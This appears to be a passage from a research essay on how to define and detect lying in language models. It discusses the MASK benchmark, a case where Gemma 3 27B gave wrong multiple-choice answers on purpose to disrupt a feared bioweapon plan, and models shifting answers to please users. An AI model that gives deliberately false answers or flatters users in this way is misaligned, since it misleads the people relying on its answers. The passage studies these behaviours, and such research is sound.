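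The definition also requires an intention to deceive. MASK's researchers wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but they did not separately check whether the model intended to mislead. In another test described by Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It probably believed that the letter was wrong, but it was hardly trying to deceive the user, because it told them what it was doing.

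Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of degree of belief cannot reveal lies, because it counts whatever the model answers as what it believes. To detect lies from answers alone, researchers have to trust some answers more than others. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's answers may vary because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and lies to achieve it. Without further evidence, this could explain away any contradiction. Researchers could test it by telling the model in some conversations that the user hopes Australia's capital is Sydney, and in others that the user hopes it is Perth. The explanation is a good one if the model's answers follow the user's hopes and return to Canberra when the user has none, but not if they change just as much with irrelevant changes of wording.

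If each conversation has its own believer, researchers who compare a neutral answer with a statement made under pressure are comparing two believers. Because both have the same weights, researchers can still use the neutral answer to infer what the second one believed, but only if the pressure has not changed the belief. That is a reasonable assumption about the US poverty rate when the prompt asks for a flattering press release and offers no new evidence, but a bad one about Gemini's identity after someone has told it that it is Qwen.
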